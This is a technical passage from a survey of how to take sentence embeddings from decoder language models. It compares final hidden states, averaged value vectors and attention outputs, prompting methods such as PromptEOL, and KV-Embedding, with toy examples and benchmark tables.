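$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\log\frac{\exp(h_t\cdot u_{x_{t+1}})}{\sum_{y\in V}\exp(h_t\cdot u_y)}, \qquad -\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_t}{\partial h_t} = u_{x_{t+1}} - \sum_{y\in V}p(y \mid x_{\le t})\,u_y$$

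The second formula shows that training pushes $h_t$ towards the output vector of the true next token and away from the average of all output vectors, weighted by their current probabilities.

The final hidden state is trained only to predict the next token. Attention in each layer computes its keys and values from the output of the layer below, so later tokens never use the output of the last layer. Later tokens do use the keys and values inside the layers, so errors in predicting those tokens also shape these keys and values.

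Zhang and colleagues point out that the loss has the form of InfoNCE, a standard loss in contrastive learning. Contrastive learning trains a model to pick the right partner for an item out of a set of candidates. For a query $q$, its right partner $k^+$ (the positive key), a candidate set $\mathcal{K}$ and a temperature $\tau$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(q,k^+)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\in\mathcal{K}}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(q,k)/\tau)}$$

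The two losses are identical when the query is $h_t$, the positive key is $u_{x_{t+1}}$, the candidates are all the output vectors, the similarity is the dot product and $\tau = 1$.

The observation is older than the work on value vectors. Kong, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2019), in *A Mutual Information Maximization Perspective of Language Representation Learning*, related InfoNCE to the usual training loss for the case where the candidates are the whole vocabulary. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) rewrites the loss as

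$$\mathcal{L}_t = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{y\ne x_{t+1}}\exp(h_t\cdot u_y - h_t\cdot u_{x_{t+1}})\Big)$$

which shows that it depends only on how far the true token's dot product is ahead of the others.

### What the match implies about meaning

Any classifier that ends in a softmax has a loss of this form, so the match is not evidence about what a trained hidden state contains, but it does show what training compares. When engineers train a model to produce sentence vectors, they often use the same formula with two related texts as the query and positive key. In next-token prediction, the positive key is a single token, and no term in the loss compares one sentence with another.

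Zhang and colleagues conclude that a pooled hidden state inherits a space built to tell tokens apart. They may well be right, but the algebra alone doesn't show it. Kong and colleagues describe BERT's training in the same framework, with a masked word in place of the next word, so fitting that framework can't explain why encoders and decoders differ. *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?* (2026) similarly argues that neither kind of pretraining operates at the sentence level.

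The loss also leaves more room for meaning than the phrase "next-token prediction" suggests. Dividing the probabilities of two tokens gives

$$h_t\cdot(u_x-u_y) = \log\frac{p(x \mid x_{\le t})}{p(y \mid x_{\le t})}$$

A model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but its hidden state has only a few thousand dimensions, so the full list of next-token probabilities normally determines $h_t$. The normalised final hidden state therefore contains exactly the information in the next-token distribution, including the tiny probabilities of words that almost never come next. The loss hardly depends on these tiny probabilities, so a model can keep information about the rest of the sentence in them with almost no increase in loss.

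### Two sentences with the same next word

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with two unfinished texts. In one, a merger has gone through and the CEO comments on the deal, and in the other, a patient has recovered and the surgeon comments on the procedure. Both texts stop where a word like "done" or "successful" should come next.

A toy model with three dimensions and four tokens has the output vectors $(2,1,0)$ for "done", $(2,-1,0)$ for "successful", $(-2,0,1)$ for "CEO" and $(-2,0,-1)$ for "surgeon". The hidden states below are invented, and the probabilities are calculated from them.

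| Text so far | Hidden state | done | successful | CEO | surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The CEO said the deal was | (1.5, 0.2, 0.3) | 0.597 | 0.400 | 0.0016 | 0.0009 |
| The surgeon said the procedure was | (1.5, −0.2, −0.3) | 0.400 | 0.597 | 0.0009 | 0.0016 |
| The deal was done, said the | (−1.5, 0, 1.5) | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.952 | 0.047 |

The final hidden states for a text about the CEO's deal and one about the surgeon's procedure have a cosine of 0.89, although the texts have different subjects. For the two texts about the deal, the cosine is −0.55, because the next word should be an adjective in one and refer to a person in the other.

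The third coordinate separates business from medicine, so a classifier could read the topic from it. Setting it to zero in the first row would change the loss on "done" by only about 0.0001. The coordinate is too small to affect the cosine much, so the topic is hard to detect with STS, which compares vectors by their cosine.

*Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical basis for the example, using an idealised model in which training can place each context's vector freely. If the same set of tokens can follow two contexts, the contexts' vectors converge on the same direction and their cosine approaches 1, even if the tokens' frequencies differ between the two contexts. A four-layer transformer showed this pattern on simplified children's stories with a vocabulary of 104 tokens. The theory assumes that the vectors have at least as many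 dimensions as there are tokens in the vocabulary, and that training continues until the loss can't fall any further. Neither assumption holds for a large language model.

Contexts followed by similar words also often have similar meanings. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, trained a model on sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". Contexts about animals ended up on one side of the representation space and contexts about plants on the other, because different nouns can follow them. Next-token training works against sentence meaning only where similarity in next words doesn't match similarity in meaning, as in the example of the deal.

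The length of training may also matter. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small decoders on toy languages in which every context is unique and has one correct answer. In the simplest language, a serial number, a shade of red and a kind of circle lead to the answer "red circle". Around the 30th pass through the data, the last-layer vectors grouped by shared colour and shape, so red circles lay closer to red squares than to blue stars. By the 10,000th pass, this grouping had weakened, and in the largest models the vectors for different answers were close to equally far apart. Grouping by answer was generally strongest in the layers nearest the output.

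Language models usually train on most of their text only once, so they may never get near that end state. The experiments show that next-token training can remove similarity of meaning from the last layer, but they don't show how much of it a real model loses.

### Predicting the next token and later ones

Zhang and colleagues looked for the influence of next-token prediction in trained models using two probes, which test what can be predicted from a vector. The first probe predicted the next token after the start of a sentence. It was 15 to 20 accuracy points better with hidden states than with value vectors averaged over tokens and layers. One would expect a gap like this from the training loss, and averaging widens it by obscuring which word came last.

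The second probe looked further ahead. From 1,600 long documents, Zhang and colleagues took opening passages of 50 to 150 tokens. For a position $k$ steps beyond a passage of length $t$, they calculated the attention output using only the values of the passage:

$$z_{t+k} = \sum_{j\le t}\alpha_{t+k,j}\,v_j$$

They applied the output projection $W_O$ as usual and multiplied the result with the output vectors to rank the whole vocabulary. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, where the correct token counts as 1 if it ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second and so on, and 0 beyond rank 100. They scored each method at its best layer.

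For the next token, the last hidden state scored above 0.7 and the values about 0.5. A control that pooled hidden states using attention weights scored below 0.2. Two and three steps ahead, the values led both alternatives by roughly 0.10 to 0.15, and the score of the last hidden state fell sharply. (By the paper's formula, $k=1$ would already be the token after next, but the discussion treats it as the next token.)

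This comparison is unfair as a test of two sentence vectors, because the weights $\alpha_{t+k,j}$ depend on the query at position $t+k$, which comes from the token just before the one to be predicted. Suppose the passage mentions New York and the later text returns to it. When the target is "York", the query comes from "New", and a head can use it to find the earlier mention. Elhage and colleagues described heads that do this kind of copying. The model computes the last hidden state of the passage before the second "New" appears, so that state can't depend on it. Zhang and colleagues note that these weights are not available to someone who wants one vector for a finished text.

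The readout method also puts the hidden state at a disadvantage. Multiplying the hidden state by the output vectors ranks candidates for the next token. If the ranking stays the same for every $k$, as the sharp fall suggests, then the score at two steps measures how high the second word ranks as a candidate for the first. After "She flew to", "New" would rank high and "York" low, even if the hidden state encodes that she flew to New York. Training a separate readout for each distance would show whether the hidden state contains information about later words.

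The control with weighted hidden states partly answers the objection, since it also used attention weights and still did worse than the values. But $W_O$ has learned to translate mixtures of values, whereas only the hidden states at the last layer have a matching translation into the space of the output vectors. It is also not entirely clear what the values' score measures. The paper's list of methods describes a uniform average, but its formula, its figure caption and the conference slides of Zhang and colleagues describe a weighted one.

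The probe supports the more modest claim that the attention values of a passage hold content that later tokens can use, and that the last hidden state, read in the usual way, is specialised for predicting the next token.

That specialisation is less of a problem when the upcoming words describe the content. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) had Qwen3 14B write 128 tokens imagining the scene behind each of 1,024 image captions. They tested whether captions with similar vectors belonged to images that a vision model also represents as similar. Their measure of agreement was 0.410 when they averaged the final hidden states over the generated tokens and 0.184 when they averaged them over the prompt.

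Training also fitted each of those states to predict one token, so next-token training doesn't keep meaning out of the last layer. Part of the gain may come from knowledge the model adds while writing, which would be missing if it only read the caption.

### How far prompting repairs the read-out

PromptEOL applies the same idea to a single token by making the next token a one-word summary of the sentence. The sentences about the CEO's deal and the surgeon's procedure no longer lead to the same next word, so training the final hidden state to predict the next token now helps it carry the sentence's meaning.

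Tang and Yang (2026) measured the effect on three models in *KV-Embedding*, using the final layer throughout and seven kinds of task from MTEB. The table gives the averages multiplied by 100. "Repeated input" is Springer and colleagues' Echo method, and the last two rows show results for Tang and Yang's own method.

| Method | Qwen3 4B | Mistral 7B instruct | LLaMA-3.1 8B instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
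| Last token | 27.21 | 32.45 | 30.73 |
| Mean pooling | 33.31 | 37.75 | 35.07 |
| PromptEOL | 44.78 | 45.37 | 47.02 |
| Repeated input | 43.75 | 50.08 | 50.34 |
| KV-Embedding without re-routing | 40.96 | 45.02 | 45.13 |
| KV-Embedding | 49.37 | 53.41 | 52.70 |

PromptEOL improves on the plain last token by 13 to 18 points, and by 30 to 39 on the STS tasks alone, without changing the weights or the read-out point. Zheng and colleagues held the prompt constant and found that attention outputs beat final hidden states by 4.5 points on a similar collection of STS sets. The models differ, but the prompt clearly matters far more than the choice between those two vectors.

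A one-word summary can lose details that a task depends on. One MTEB task is to spot duplicate questions in a technical support forum, where the answer depends on small details. With Mistral, PromptEOL scores 17.49 on this task, compared with 58.81 for mean pooling and 79.16 for repeated input. The averages in the table don't show such differences. They also weight every kind of task equally, so the single summarisation dataset counts as much as all eight STS datasets together.

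Repeating the input addresses a different weakness: early tokens can't reflect later words. Springer and colleagues use a prompt such as "Rewrite the sentence: x, rewritten sentence: x". The instruction to rewrite makes the model more likely to draw on the first copy while it processes the second. The method improves on mean pooling by 10 to 15 points in the table, although some of that gain may come from the instruction. It also doubles the length of the text, so attention takes up to four times as much compute.

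The reversed-text method is another check on missing context. On LLaMA-2 7B, Lin and colleagues report an STS average of 75.17 for repeated input, and 79.05 after adding a vector from the reversed text. Averaging any two good vectors can help a little. Averaging the vectors from two ordinary prompts, Pretended CoT and Knowledge, gives 78.42, about 1.2 points above the better prompt alone. Adding reversed text to Knowledge gains 2.7 points, so averaging alone seems to explain only part of the improvement.

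### Re-routing the last token's keys and values

KV-Embedding gives early tokens access to the whole text without repeating it. It relies on the last token, the only one that can draw on all of the text. Tang and Yang checked this by training classifiers on the keys and values at different positions in Mistral. On film reviews, the classifiers identified the sentiment with 51.4 per cent accuracy from the first token, 73.0 from the middle and 85.2 from the last.

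The method wraps the text in a prompt that asks the model to compress it into one word. In a chosen set of layers it then changes how attention works:

1. The layer computes keys and values for all tokens as usual. These come from the hidden states of the layer below, so the last token's key $k_n$ and value $v_n$ are available before any attention takes place.
2. It places a copy of $k_n$ and $v_n$ in front of the text, at an extra position 0.
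3. Every token $i$ now attends to position 0 as well as to itself and the tokens on its left. Its score for position 0 is $q_i\cdot k_n/\sqrt{d_h} + b$, with $b = 1$.
4. After the last layer, the method averages the last token's hidden state with the mean over all tokens and scales the result to length 1.

For each head, the mixture of values becomes

$$z_i = \alpha_{i,0}\,v_n + \sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{i,j}\,v_j$$

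The bias $b$ multiplies the weight of the summary by about 2.7 before the weights are scaled to add up to 1. If the second token in a text would otherwise attend equally to the summary, the first token and itself, the bias changes the weights from a third each to 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21.

In step 3, the last token receives only a second copy of its own value, so it gains no new content. It benefits one layer later, when it attends to earlier tokens that now reflect the whole text.

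Tang and Yang choose the layers by estimating how compressed the vectors are, which gives layers 12 to 21 for Qwen3 4B. The exact choice isn't critical. The middle or last third of that model's layers scores within half a point of the selected layers, while the first third scores more than eight points lower.

Tang and Yang isolated the effect of re-routing by switching it off while keeping the prompt and pooling the same. The average score for Qwen3 4B fell from 49.37 to 40.96, and the other two models' averages fell by similar amounts. These drops overstate how much re-routing adds to the best ordinary read-out, because without re-routing the method averages a good last-token vector with a mean over tokens that lack context, and scores below PromptEOL on all three models.

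A closer comparison uses only the last token's final hidden state. With re-routing, this state scores 49.3 on Qwen3 4B and 50.4 on Mistral, compared with 44.8 and 45.4 for PromptEOL, which uses a slightly different prompt. Access to the whole text therefore seems to raise the score by about five points in these two models.

Removing the causal mask is a simpler way to provide that access, but it lowered scores in Tang and Yang's tests. When every token could attend in both directions, the plain last-token average fell from 27.21 to 22.28 on Qwen3 4B and from 32.45 to 25.52 on Mistral. The models had not been trained on hidden states computed that way. Re-routing, by contrast, adds only a key and a value that the model computed under its usual mask.

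Tang and Yang also report large gains on long documents, but the baselines seem to have failed there. On one of the twelve document collections, with documents cut to 1,024 tokens, PromptEOL, repeated input and a third method all score exactly 0.1515 on all three models. The identical scores suggest that the vectors hardly distinguished the documents, so the size of the gain means little.

Missing context also affects the weights a model learns. *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?* compares encoders and decoders trained from random weights under the same conditions. The encoders consistently produced better sentence vectors. The paper attributes this mainly to the pretraining objective, although the two kinds of model also differed in layer design. Its measurements suggest that what a decoder learned from left-to-right prediction changes only gradually, even after it gains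 attention in both directions and starts training on sentences.

Attention outputs come from the same masked computation as the final hidden state, so missing context can't by itself explain why $A_L$ usually matches human ratings better under the same prompt. Next-token training is a better candidate, because it acts on the whole final hidden state, including whatever the feed-forward layers add to turn a summary into a particular word. Tang and Yang tested re-routing only on final hidden states. If it improved $A_L$ by a similar amount, missing context and the effect of next-token training would be largely separate weaknesses.

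## Inside attention: value vectors, attention weights and the output projection

To produce an attention output, the model computes value vectors, mixes them by attention weight and applies the output projection $W_O$. Zhang and colleagues compared sentence vectors taken after each operation, which shows how much the values, the weights and the projection each contribute.

### Three vectors from one sublayer

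Value aggregation (VA) uses only the value vectors. In each layer $l$ it joins a token's value vectors from all $H$ heads end to end. It then averages over the $N$ tokens of the text and over a chosen set of layers $S$:

$$v_n^{l} = [v_n^{l,1};\dots;v_n^{l,H}], \qquad \mathrm{VA} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{l\in S}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} v_n^{l}$$

Every token counts equally. VA needs no prompt, and a single ordinary pass through the model produces all the values.

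Weighted value aggregation (WVA) replaces the equal weights with the attention weights of the last token:

$$z_N^{l,h} = \sum_{j=1}^{N}\alpha_{N,j}^{l,h}\,v_j^{l,h}, \qquad \mathrm{WVA} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{l\in S}\,[z_N^{l,1};\dots;z_N^{l,H}]$$

If every head has its own values, this is what the model itself computes for the last token just before the output projection. AlignedWVA adds the projection:

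$$\mathrm{AlignedWVA} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{l\in S}\,[z_N^{l,1};\dots;z_N^{l,H}]\,W_O^{l} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{l\in S} a_N^{l}$$

AlignedWVA is therefore the mean of the last token's attention outputs over the chosen layers, while $A_L$ is their sum over all layers. Under cosine similarity, the two differ only in which layers they include. Zhang and colleagues chose layers 20 to 27 of 32 for LLaMA-2 7B, so their vector is $(A_{27} - A_{19})/8$. For Qwen3 8B, they chose layers 26, 27, 29, 30 and 31.

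The projection matters when a method adds vectors from different layers. Each layer has its own matrix $W_V$, so the fifth coordinate of a value vector in layer 20 has no fixed relation to the fifth coordinate in layer 21. Even within one head the coordinates are arbitrary. For any invertible matrix $R$,

$$(u\,W_V R)(R^{-1}W_O) = u\,W_V W_O$$

Replacing $W_V$ with $W_V R$ and $W_O$ with $R^{-1}W_O$ would therefore leave the model's generated text unchanged, but it would change VA, WVA and their cosines. Attention outputs avoid this problem because all layers write into the same residual stream.

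A toy example shows what the attention weights can add. A layer with two heads processes the sentences "man carries dog" and "dog carries man". In both heads, the value vector is (1, 0) for "dog", (0, 1) for "man" and zero for "carries", regardless of word position. One head gives a weight of 0.9 to the carrier and 0.1 to the one being carried, and the other head does the reverse.

| Method | man carries dog | dog carries man | Cosine |
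|---|---|---|---|
| VA | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 1 |
| WVA | (0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9) | 0.22 |

In this example, only the attention weights can differ between the two sentences. In a real model, the values in deeper layers depend on the earlier words, so VA reflects word order to some extent.

### The route from a sentence to later tokens

It makes sense to look for meaning in the values because later tokens can draw on earlier ones only through attention. Apart from influencing the choice of the next token, a sentence affects the rest of the text only through its keys and values. Tang and Yang use the same route in KV-Embedding.

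All the keys and values of a sentence, taken together, therefore contain whatever the model can use of it later. Their average may contain much less. VA leaves out the keys, which determine what a later word can retrieve from which token. It also merges all tokens into one vector, so two sentences with quite different sets of values can have the same average. The route through attention makes values a sensible place to look, but it can't show that an average of them represents a sentence well. (Zhang and colleagues also tried averaging queries, keys and feed-forward activations, and all three scored lower.)

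### From truth conditions to likely continuations

Zhang and colleagues support their choice with an argument from the philosophy of language. It starts from the idea that to know what a sentence means is to know when it would be true. For a set $X$ of possible contexts, each sentence $s$ has a truth function and a truth set:

$$[\![s]\!]: X \to \{0,1\}, \qquad T(s) = \{x\in X : [\![s]\!](x) = 1\}$$

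In their conference slides, Zhang and colleagues define the similarity of two sentences as the proportion of possible worlds in which both have the same truth value. For example, "The lab key is in my pocket" and "I can open the lab door" are true in different sets of contexts, because the second also depends on whether the key fits and whether the speaker may enter.

Nobody can list all possible contexts, so Zhang and colleagues use the possible continuations of a text instead. They assume that each continuation corresponds to a truth condition and that its probability is proportional to that condition's weight. Under these assumptions, a vector that better represents the distribution of continuations should also better represent the sentence. They hypothesise that averaged value vectors do this better than hidden states.

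They credit the starting point to the philosopher Donald Davidson, but his theory was different. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010), Davidson wanted a theory that yields statements such as "'Amelia sings' is true if and only if Amelia sings", without any objects that serve as meanings. The view that a sentence's meaning is a function from possible worlds to truth values is called possible-worlds semantics. A well-known problem with this view is that "2 + 2 = 4" and "There are infinitely many prime numbers" mean the same thing, because both are true in every possible world, and the similarity measure in the slides would give them a perfect score.

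That measure also fails for everyday sentences. Suppose two unrelated sentences are each true in 1% of worlds, independently. They have the same truth value in $0.99^2 + 0.01^2 = 98\%$ of worlds, so they appear almost identical because both are usually false. If we counted only the worlds where at least one is true, they would agree in about 0.5% of them.

The probabilistic version is also flawed. Zhang and colleagues define a weight $w_x$ as the likelihood that the sentence is true in context $x$, but they also require the weights to add up to 1 over all contexts. A sentence that is true in every one of a thousand contexts should have a weight of 1 in each, for a total of 1,000. The definition conflates how probable a context is with whether the sentence is true in it.

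The step from truth to continuations is an empirical matter, and there is evidence on it. People tend not to repeat what they have just implied. After "I have two cats", the sentence "I have a cat" must be true but is an unlikely thing to say, while "One is orange" is a natural continuation that may be false. Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tested whether a model's probabilities still reveal entailment, which holds when the truth of one sentence guarantees the truth of another. With \$ marking the end of a text, their score for sentences $x$ and $y$ is

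$$\hat E(x,y) = \log p(xy) - \log p(x\$) - \log p(yy) + \log p(y\$)$$

The score compares how likely $y$ is after $x$ with how likely $y$ is after itself. If speakers always avoided redundancy, an entailed sentence would be as unlikely as a repetition. The score would then be near zero when $x$ entails $y$ and higher when it does not.

On four general datasets, the score separated entailed sentences from others better than chance, but entailed sentences scored higher, the opposite of what the theory predicts. In tests on connectives such as "and" and "or", the predicted direction worked better. People are also more redundant than the theory predicts. In six text collections, 0.24% to 1.88% of sentences followed logically from the previous five. Continuation probabilities therefore carry some information about truth, but not in the simple proportion that the argument assumes.

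The argument could leave truth out altogether. Liu, Trager and colleagues (2023), in *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models*, define the meaning of a sentence for a model directly as the distribution of its continuations. To compare sentences $u$ and $v$, they sample $n = 20$ continuations of each, up to 20 tokens long, and check how differently the two sentences predict them:

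$$d(u,v) \approx \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{t\in T_u\cup T_v}\big|\log M_u(t) - \log M_v(t)\big|$$

$T_u$ and $T_v$ are the two samples, and $M_u(t)$ is the probability of continuation $t$ after $u$, adjusted for the length of $t$. A small distance means high similarity.

With Falcon-7B, this measure, based on sampled continuations, averages 65.7 on the seven STS sets. Comparing only the model's next-token predictions gives 22.4, or 24.5 when the predictions are averaged over all tokens in the sentence. Longer continuations therefore reflect meaning far better than the next word does. The method uses no prompt. Its score is well above the one Zheng and colleagues measured for the mean-pooled final hidden state of LLaMA-2 7B, but below those they measured for the same model's hidden states and attention outputs with PromptEOL.

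These results support the link between meaning and continuations. They don't bear on the last step, from continuations to averaged values.

### Matching the two parts of a long text

Zhang and colleagues tested that last step on LongBench v2, a benchmark of long texts. They cut each text in two at a random point between a quarter and three quarters of its length. In each layer, they averaged the value vectors over the tokens of each part, and separately averaged the hidden states. For each first part, they then ranked the second parts by the similarity of these averages. They measured recall, the share of first parts whose true continuation ranked first, in the top five or in the top ten.

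VA's recall rose steadily with depth and was higher than that of hidden states on all three measures in the deeper layers. Hidden states did better only in the earliest layers, then their recall dropped quickly and recovered only partly towards the end of the model.

This is good evidence that averaged values identify a text better than averaged hidden states do. It is weaker evidence about continuations, because the test involves no continuation probabilities. The two parts of a text share names, technical terms and style, so many of them could be matched correctly using vectors that encode only which words occur. Zhang and colleagues compare VA only with hidden states here, so it is unknown how well a simple count of shared words would do.

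### What the value matrix changes

A value vector contains no information that the model did not already have in the hidden state. It is the normalised hidden state from the layer below, multiplied by $W_V$. Because this multiplication is linear, the matrix can move outside the average:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} v_n^{l} = \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathrm{Norm}(h_{l-1,n})\Big)W_V^{l}$$

For a single layer, VA is the average normalised hidden state times a fixed matrix, $W_V$. In LLaMA-2 7B, $W_V$ is 4,096 × 4,096, so if it is invertible, the two averages contain the same information. In Qwen3 8B, $W_V$ reduces 4,096 numbers to 1,024 and necessarily loses some information.

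The matrix does change the cosine. If $x$ and $y$ are the averages for two texts, their cosine after multiplication is

$$\cos(xW_V,\,yW_V) = \frac{x\,W_VW_V^{\top}y^{\top}}{\lVert xW_V\rVert\,\lVert yW_V\rVert}$$

so $W_VW_V^{\top}$ determines how much each direction counts. Suppose that $x = (10, 1, 0)$ and $y = (10, 0, 1)$, where the large first coordinate is the same for every text. Their cosine is 0.99. If $W_V$ shrinks the first coordinate to a tenth and keeps the others, the vectors become $(1, 1, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 1)$, with a cosine of 0.5. Training adapts $W_V$ to pass on content that helps later tokens, so it plausibly turns down directions that are useless to them.

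The other difference is normalisation. Zhang and colleagues averaged the hidden states without normalising them, so a token whose vector is a hundred times longer than the rest counts a hundred times as much. Values are computed from normalised hidden states, which limits this effect. Some of VA's advantage may therefore come from normalisation, which is just as easy to apply to hidden states. Averaging normalised hidden states without $W_V$ would separate the effect of normalisation from that of $W_V$, but the published comparison doesn't include this test.

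The value vectors in deep layers may also need less context than VA's results suggest. In *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models in which the last third of layers compute each value vector only from the token's own embedding. In each of those layers, the word "bank" has the same value vector whether it means a riverbank or a financial institution. Queries and keys still depend on the context.

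In a model with 12 layers and 135 million parameters, using context-free value vectors in the deep layers lowered the validation loss from 0.854 to 0.845 bits per byte. When the model could also use ordinary context-dependent values in these layers, the loss stayed at 0.845, and in several layers training pushed the share of context-dependent values towards zero. Using context-free values in every layer, copied from the first layer, raised the loss to 0.872, so only the deep layers could do without context. At 24 layers and 780 million parameters, a version that stores the context-free values in a lookup table again had a lower loss than ordinary attention, and a higher average score over 21 benchmarks.

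In such a model, the average of the deep values would be a bag of words, depending on which tokens occur and how often but not on their order. Attention outputs could still distinguish "the man carries the dog" from "the dog carries the man", as in the toy case, because the weights depend on context. He and colleagues did not test sentence vectors. An ordinary model such as LLaMA-2 computes its deep values from the full hidden state, so these values may well hold more of the sentence. Still, the experiment shows that small models, at least, can predict text well without deep values that summarise the sentence. If deep values in large models also stay close to the original tokens, VA should do best on tasks where shared vocabulary is a strong clue, such as matching the parts of a document, and less well on sentence pairs that differ in detail.

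### Training-free scores on 14 tasks

The table shows Zhang and colleagues' results on their 14 MTEB tasks and the average over the three STS sets among them (STS17, SICK-R and STS-B). MetaEOL extends PromptEOL by putting each text into eight different prompts, written by ChatGPT, and combining the eight hidden states. FutureEOL is Zhang and colleagues' own prompt: "Forecasting the subsequent tokens: [text] in one word:", followed by an opening quotation mark.

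| Vector | Prompt | LLaMA-2 7B, all tasks | LLaMA-2 7B, STS | Qwen3 8B, all tasks | Qwen3 8B, STS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, same layers as VA | none | 33.14 | 34.32 | 32.93 | 44.90 |
| Hidden states, last layer, position-weighted | none | 40.46 | 59.81 | 28.03 | 43.12 |
| VA | none | 52.25 | 66.77 | 51.59 | 67.50 |
| Final hidden state, last token | PromptEOL | 43.55 | 76.27 | 41.77 | 69.54 |
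| Final hidden state, last token | MetaEOL | 50.83 | 78.68 | 52.72 | 75.54 |
| AlignedWVA | PromptEOL | 52.51 | 77.96 | 56.83 | 78.89 |
| AlignedWVA | FutureEOL | 54.98 | 76.09 | 56.84 | 76.13 |

VA beats the hidden states from the same layers by about 19 points on both models. On LLaMA-2, using the last layer and giving later tokens more weight in the average raises the hidden-state score to 40.46, which reduces VA's lead to about 12 points. One likely reason for the improvement is that this weighting reduces the influence of the first token, whose hidden state can be so large that it dominates a plain average.

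On STS alone, PromptEOL scores 9.5 points higher than VA on LLaMA-2 and 2.0 points higher on Qwen3. With a suitable prompt, the final hidden state therefore matches human similarity ratings better than an unprompted average of values does. VA's higher overall average comes from the other tasks, especially retrieval. The values alone can't explain why attention outputs do well on STS.

VA's STS scores improve only slightly with larger Qwen3 models. Zhang and colleagues ran VA on four sizes of Qwen3, averaging over the second half of the layers. Between the 0.6-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter models, the STS average rose from 65.0 to 66.1, while the 14-task average rose from 46.15 to 49.65.

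AlignedWVA with FutureEOL beats MetaEOL by about four points on both models. It is also much faster because it needs one pass through the model instead of eight. On a collection of about 89,000 texts, AlignedWVA took about 40 minutes and MetaEOL took about 279. Their peak memory use was almost the same.

### The prompt and the last token's attention

The last token's attention weights help only if the prompt leads that token to attend to the content. The next table compares vectors read from the last token by their average results over the 14 tasks. A dash marks a combination that Zhang and colleagues do not report.

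| Model and vector | No prompt | PromptEOL | FutureEOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B, final hidden state | 33.05 | 43.55 | – |
| LLaMA-2 7B, WVA | 32.27 | 51.98 | 54.69 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, AlignedWVA | – | 52.51 | 54.98 |
| Qwen3 8B, final hidden state | 23.93 | 41.77 | – |
| Qwen3 8B, WVA | 32.92 | 45.02 | 45.66 |
| Qwen3 8B, AlignedWVA | – | 56.83 | 56.84 |

Without a prompt, WVA on LLaMA-2 scores 32.27, slightly below the final hidden state and 20 points below VA, which weights the same values equally. The last token of an ordinary sentence is often a full stop, and it attends to whatever helps predict the start of the next sentence, so the resulting mixture of values is a poor summary of the current sentence.

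The prompt matters about as much as the read-out point, and on LLaMA-2 it matters more. There, PromptEOL raises WVA by 19.7 points, while switching from the final hidden state to AlignedWVA with PromptEOL in place adds 9.0. On Qwen3, PromptEOL adds 17.8 points to the hidden state and 12.1 to WVA, and the same switch adds 15.1. A user who takes attention outputs from unprompted text might see no improvement.

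PromptEOL hardly changes VA's average score, which goes from 52.25 to 51.67 on LLaMA-2. The causal mask explains this, because the words "means in one word" come after the sentence and can't affect the vectors of the tokens before them. The template can affect the sentence's own value vectors only through the words it puts before the sentence, but its tokens are also included when VA averages the value vectors.

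FutureEOL follows from the theory that meaning lies in likely continuations, so its results are a small test of that theory. It adds 2.7 points to WVA on LLaMA-2 across all tasks, but it ties with PromptEOL when used with AlignedWVA on Qwen3. On STS it scores 1.3 to 2.8 points below PromptEOL in three of four comparisons and 1.0 point above it in the fourth, with WVA on Qwen3. If people judged similarity by what might come next, a prompt that asks for the continuation should have helped most on STS. But the prompt's wording is clumsy, and another version might do better. Zhang and colleagues give no hidden-state score for FutureEOL, so its lead over PromptEOL hidden states combines the effects of a new prompt and a new read-out point.

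### Grouped-query attention and the output projection

Adding the output projection to WVA raises the 14-task average on LLaMA-2 by 0.5 points with PromptEOL and 0.3 with FutureEOL, and on Qwen3 by 11.8 and 11.2 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to $W_O$ aligning the values of different heads and layers in a common space. But the two models also differ in how their heads share values, so the step from WVA to AlignedWVA changes more on Qwen3.

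LLaMA-2 7B uses standard attention, where each head has its own query, key and value. Qwen3 uses grouped-query attention, which *GQA* (2023) introduced. In this design, several query heads share one key head and one value head, which saves memory during text generation because the model stores fewer keys and values. *Financial Text Classification Based On rLoRA Finetuning On Qwen3-8B model* (2025) lists Qwen3 8B as having 36 layers, each with 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads. Four query heads therefore share each value head.

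The sharing affects only the values and keys themselves. With $n_h$ query heads, $g_h$ groups and head width $d_h$, *TransMLA* (2025) gives the matrix sizes as

$$W_V \in \mathbb{R}^{d\times g_h d_h}, \qquad W_O \in \mathbb{R}^{n_h d_h\times d}$$

In Qwen3 8B, a token's joined value vector therefore has 1,024 numbers. Each of the 32 query heads still computes its own weights and its own mixture, however, and the joined mixtures have 4,096 numbers when they reach $W_O$. For query head $h$ in group $g$, the mixture is

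$$z_N^{h} = \sum_{j=1}^{N}\alpha_{N,j}^{h}\,v_j^{g}$$

To get one weight per value vector, Zhang and colleagues averaged the last token's weights over query heads before applying them. If they averaged within each group of four, which their description leaves open, WVA on Qwen3 uses

$$\bar z_N^{g} = \sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{h\in g}\alpha_{N,j}^{h}\Big)v_j^{g} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{h\in g} z_N^{h}$$

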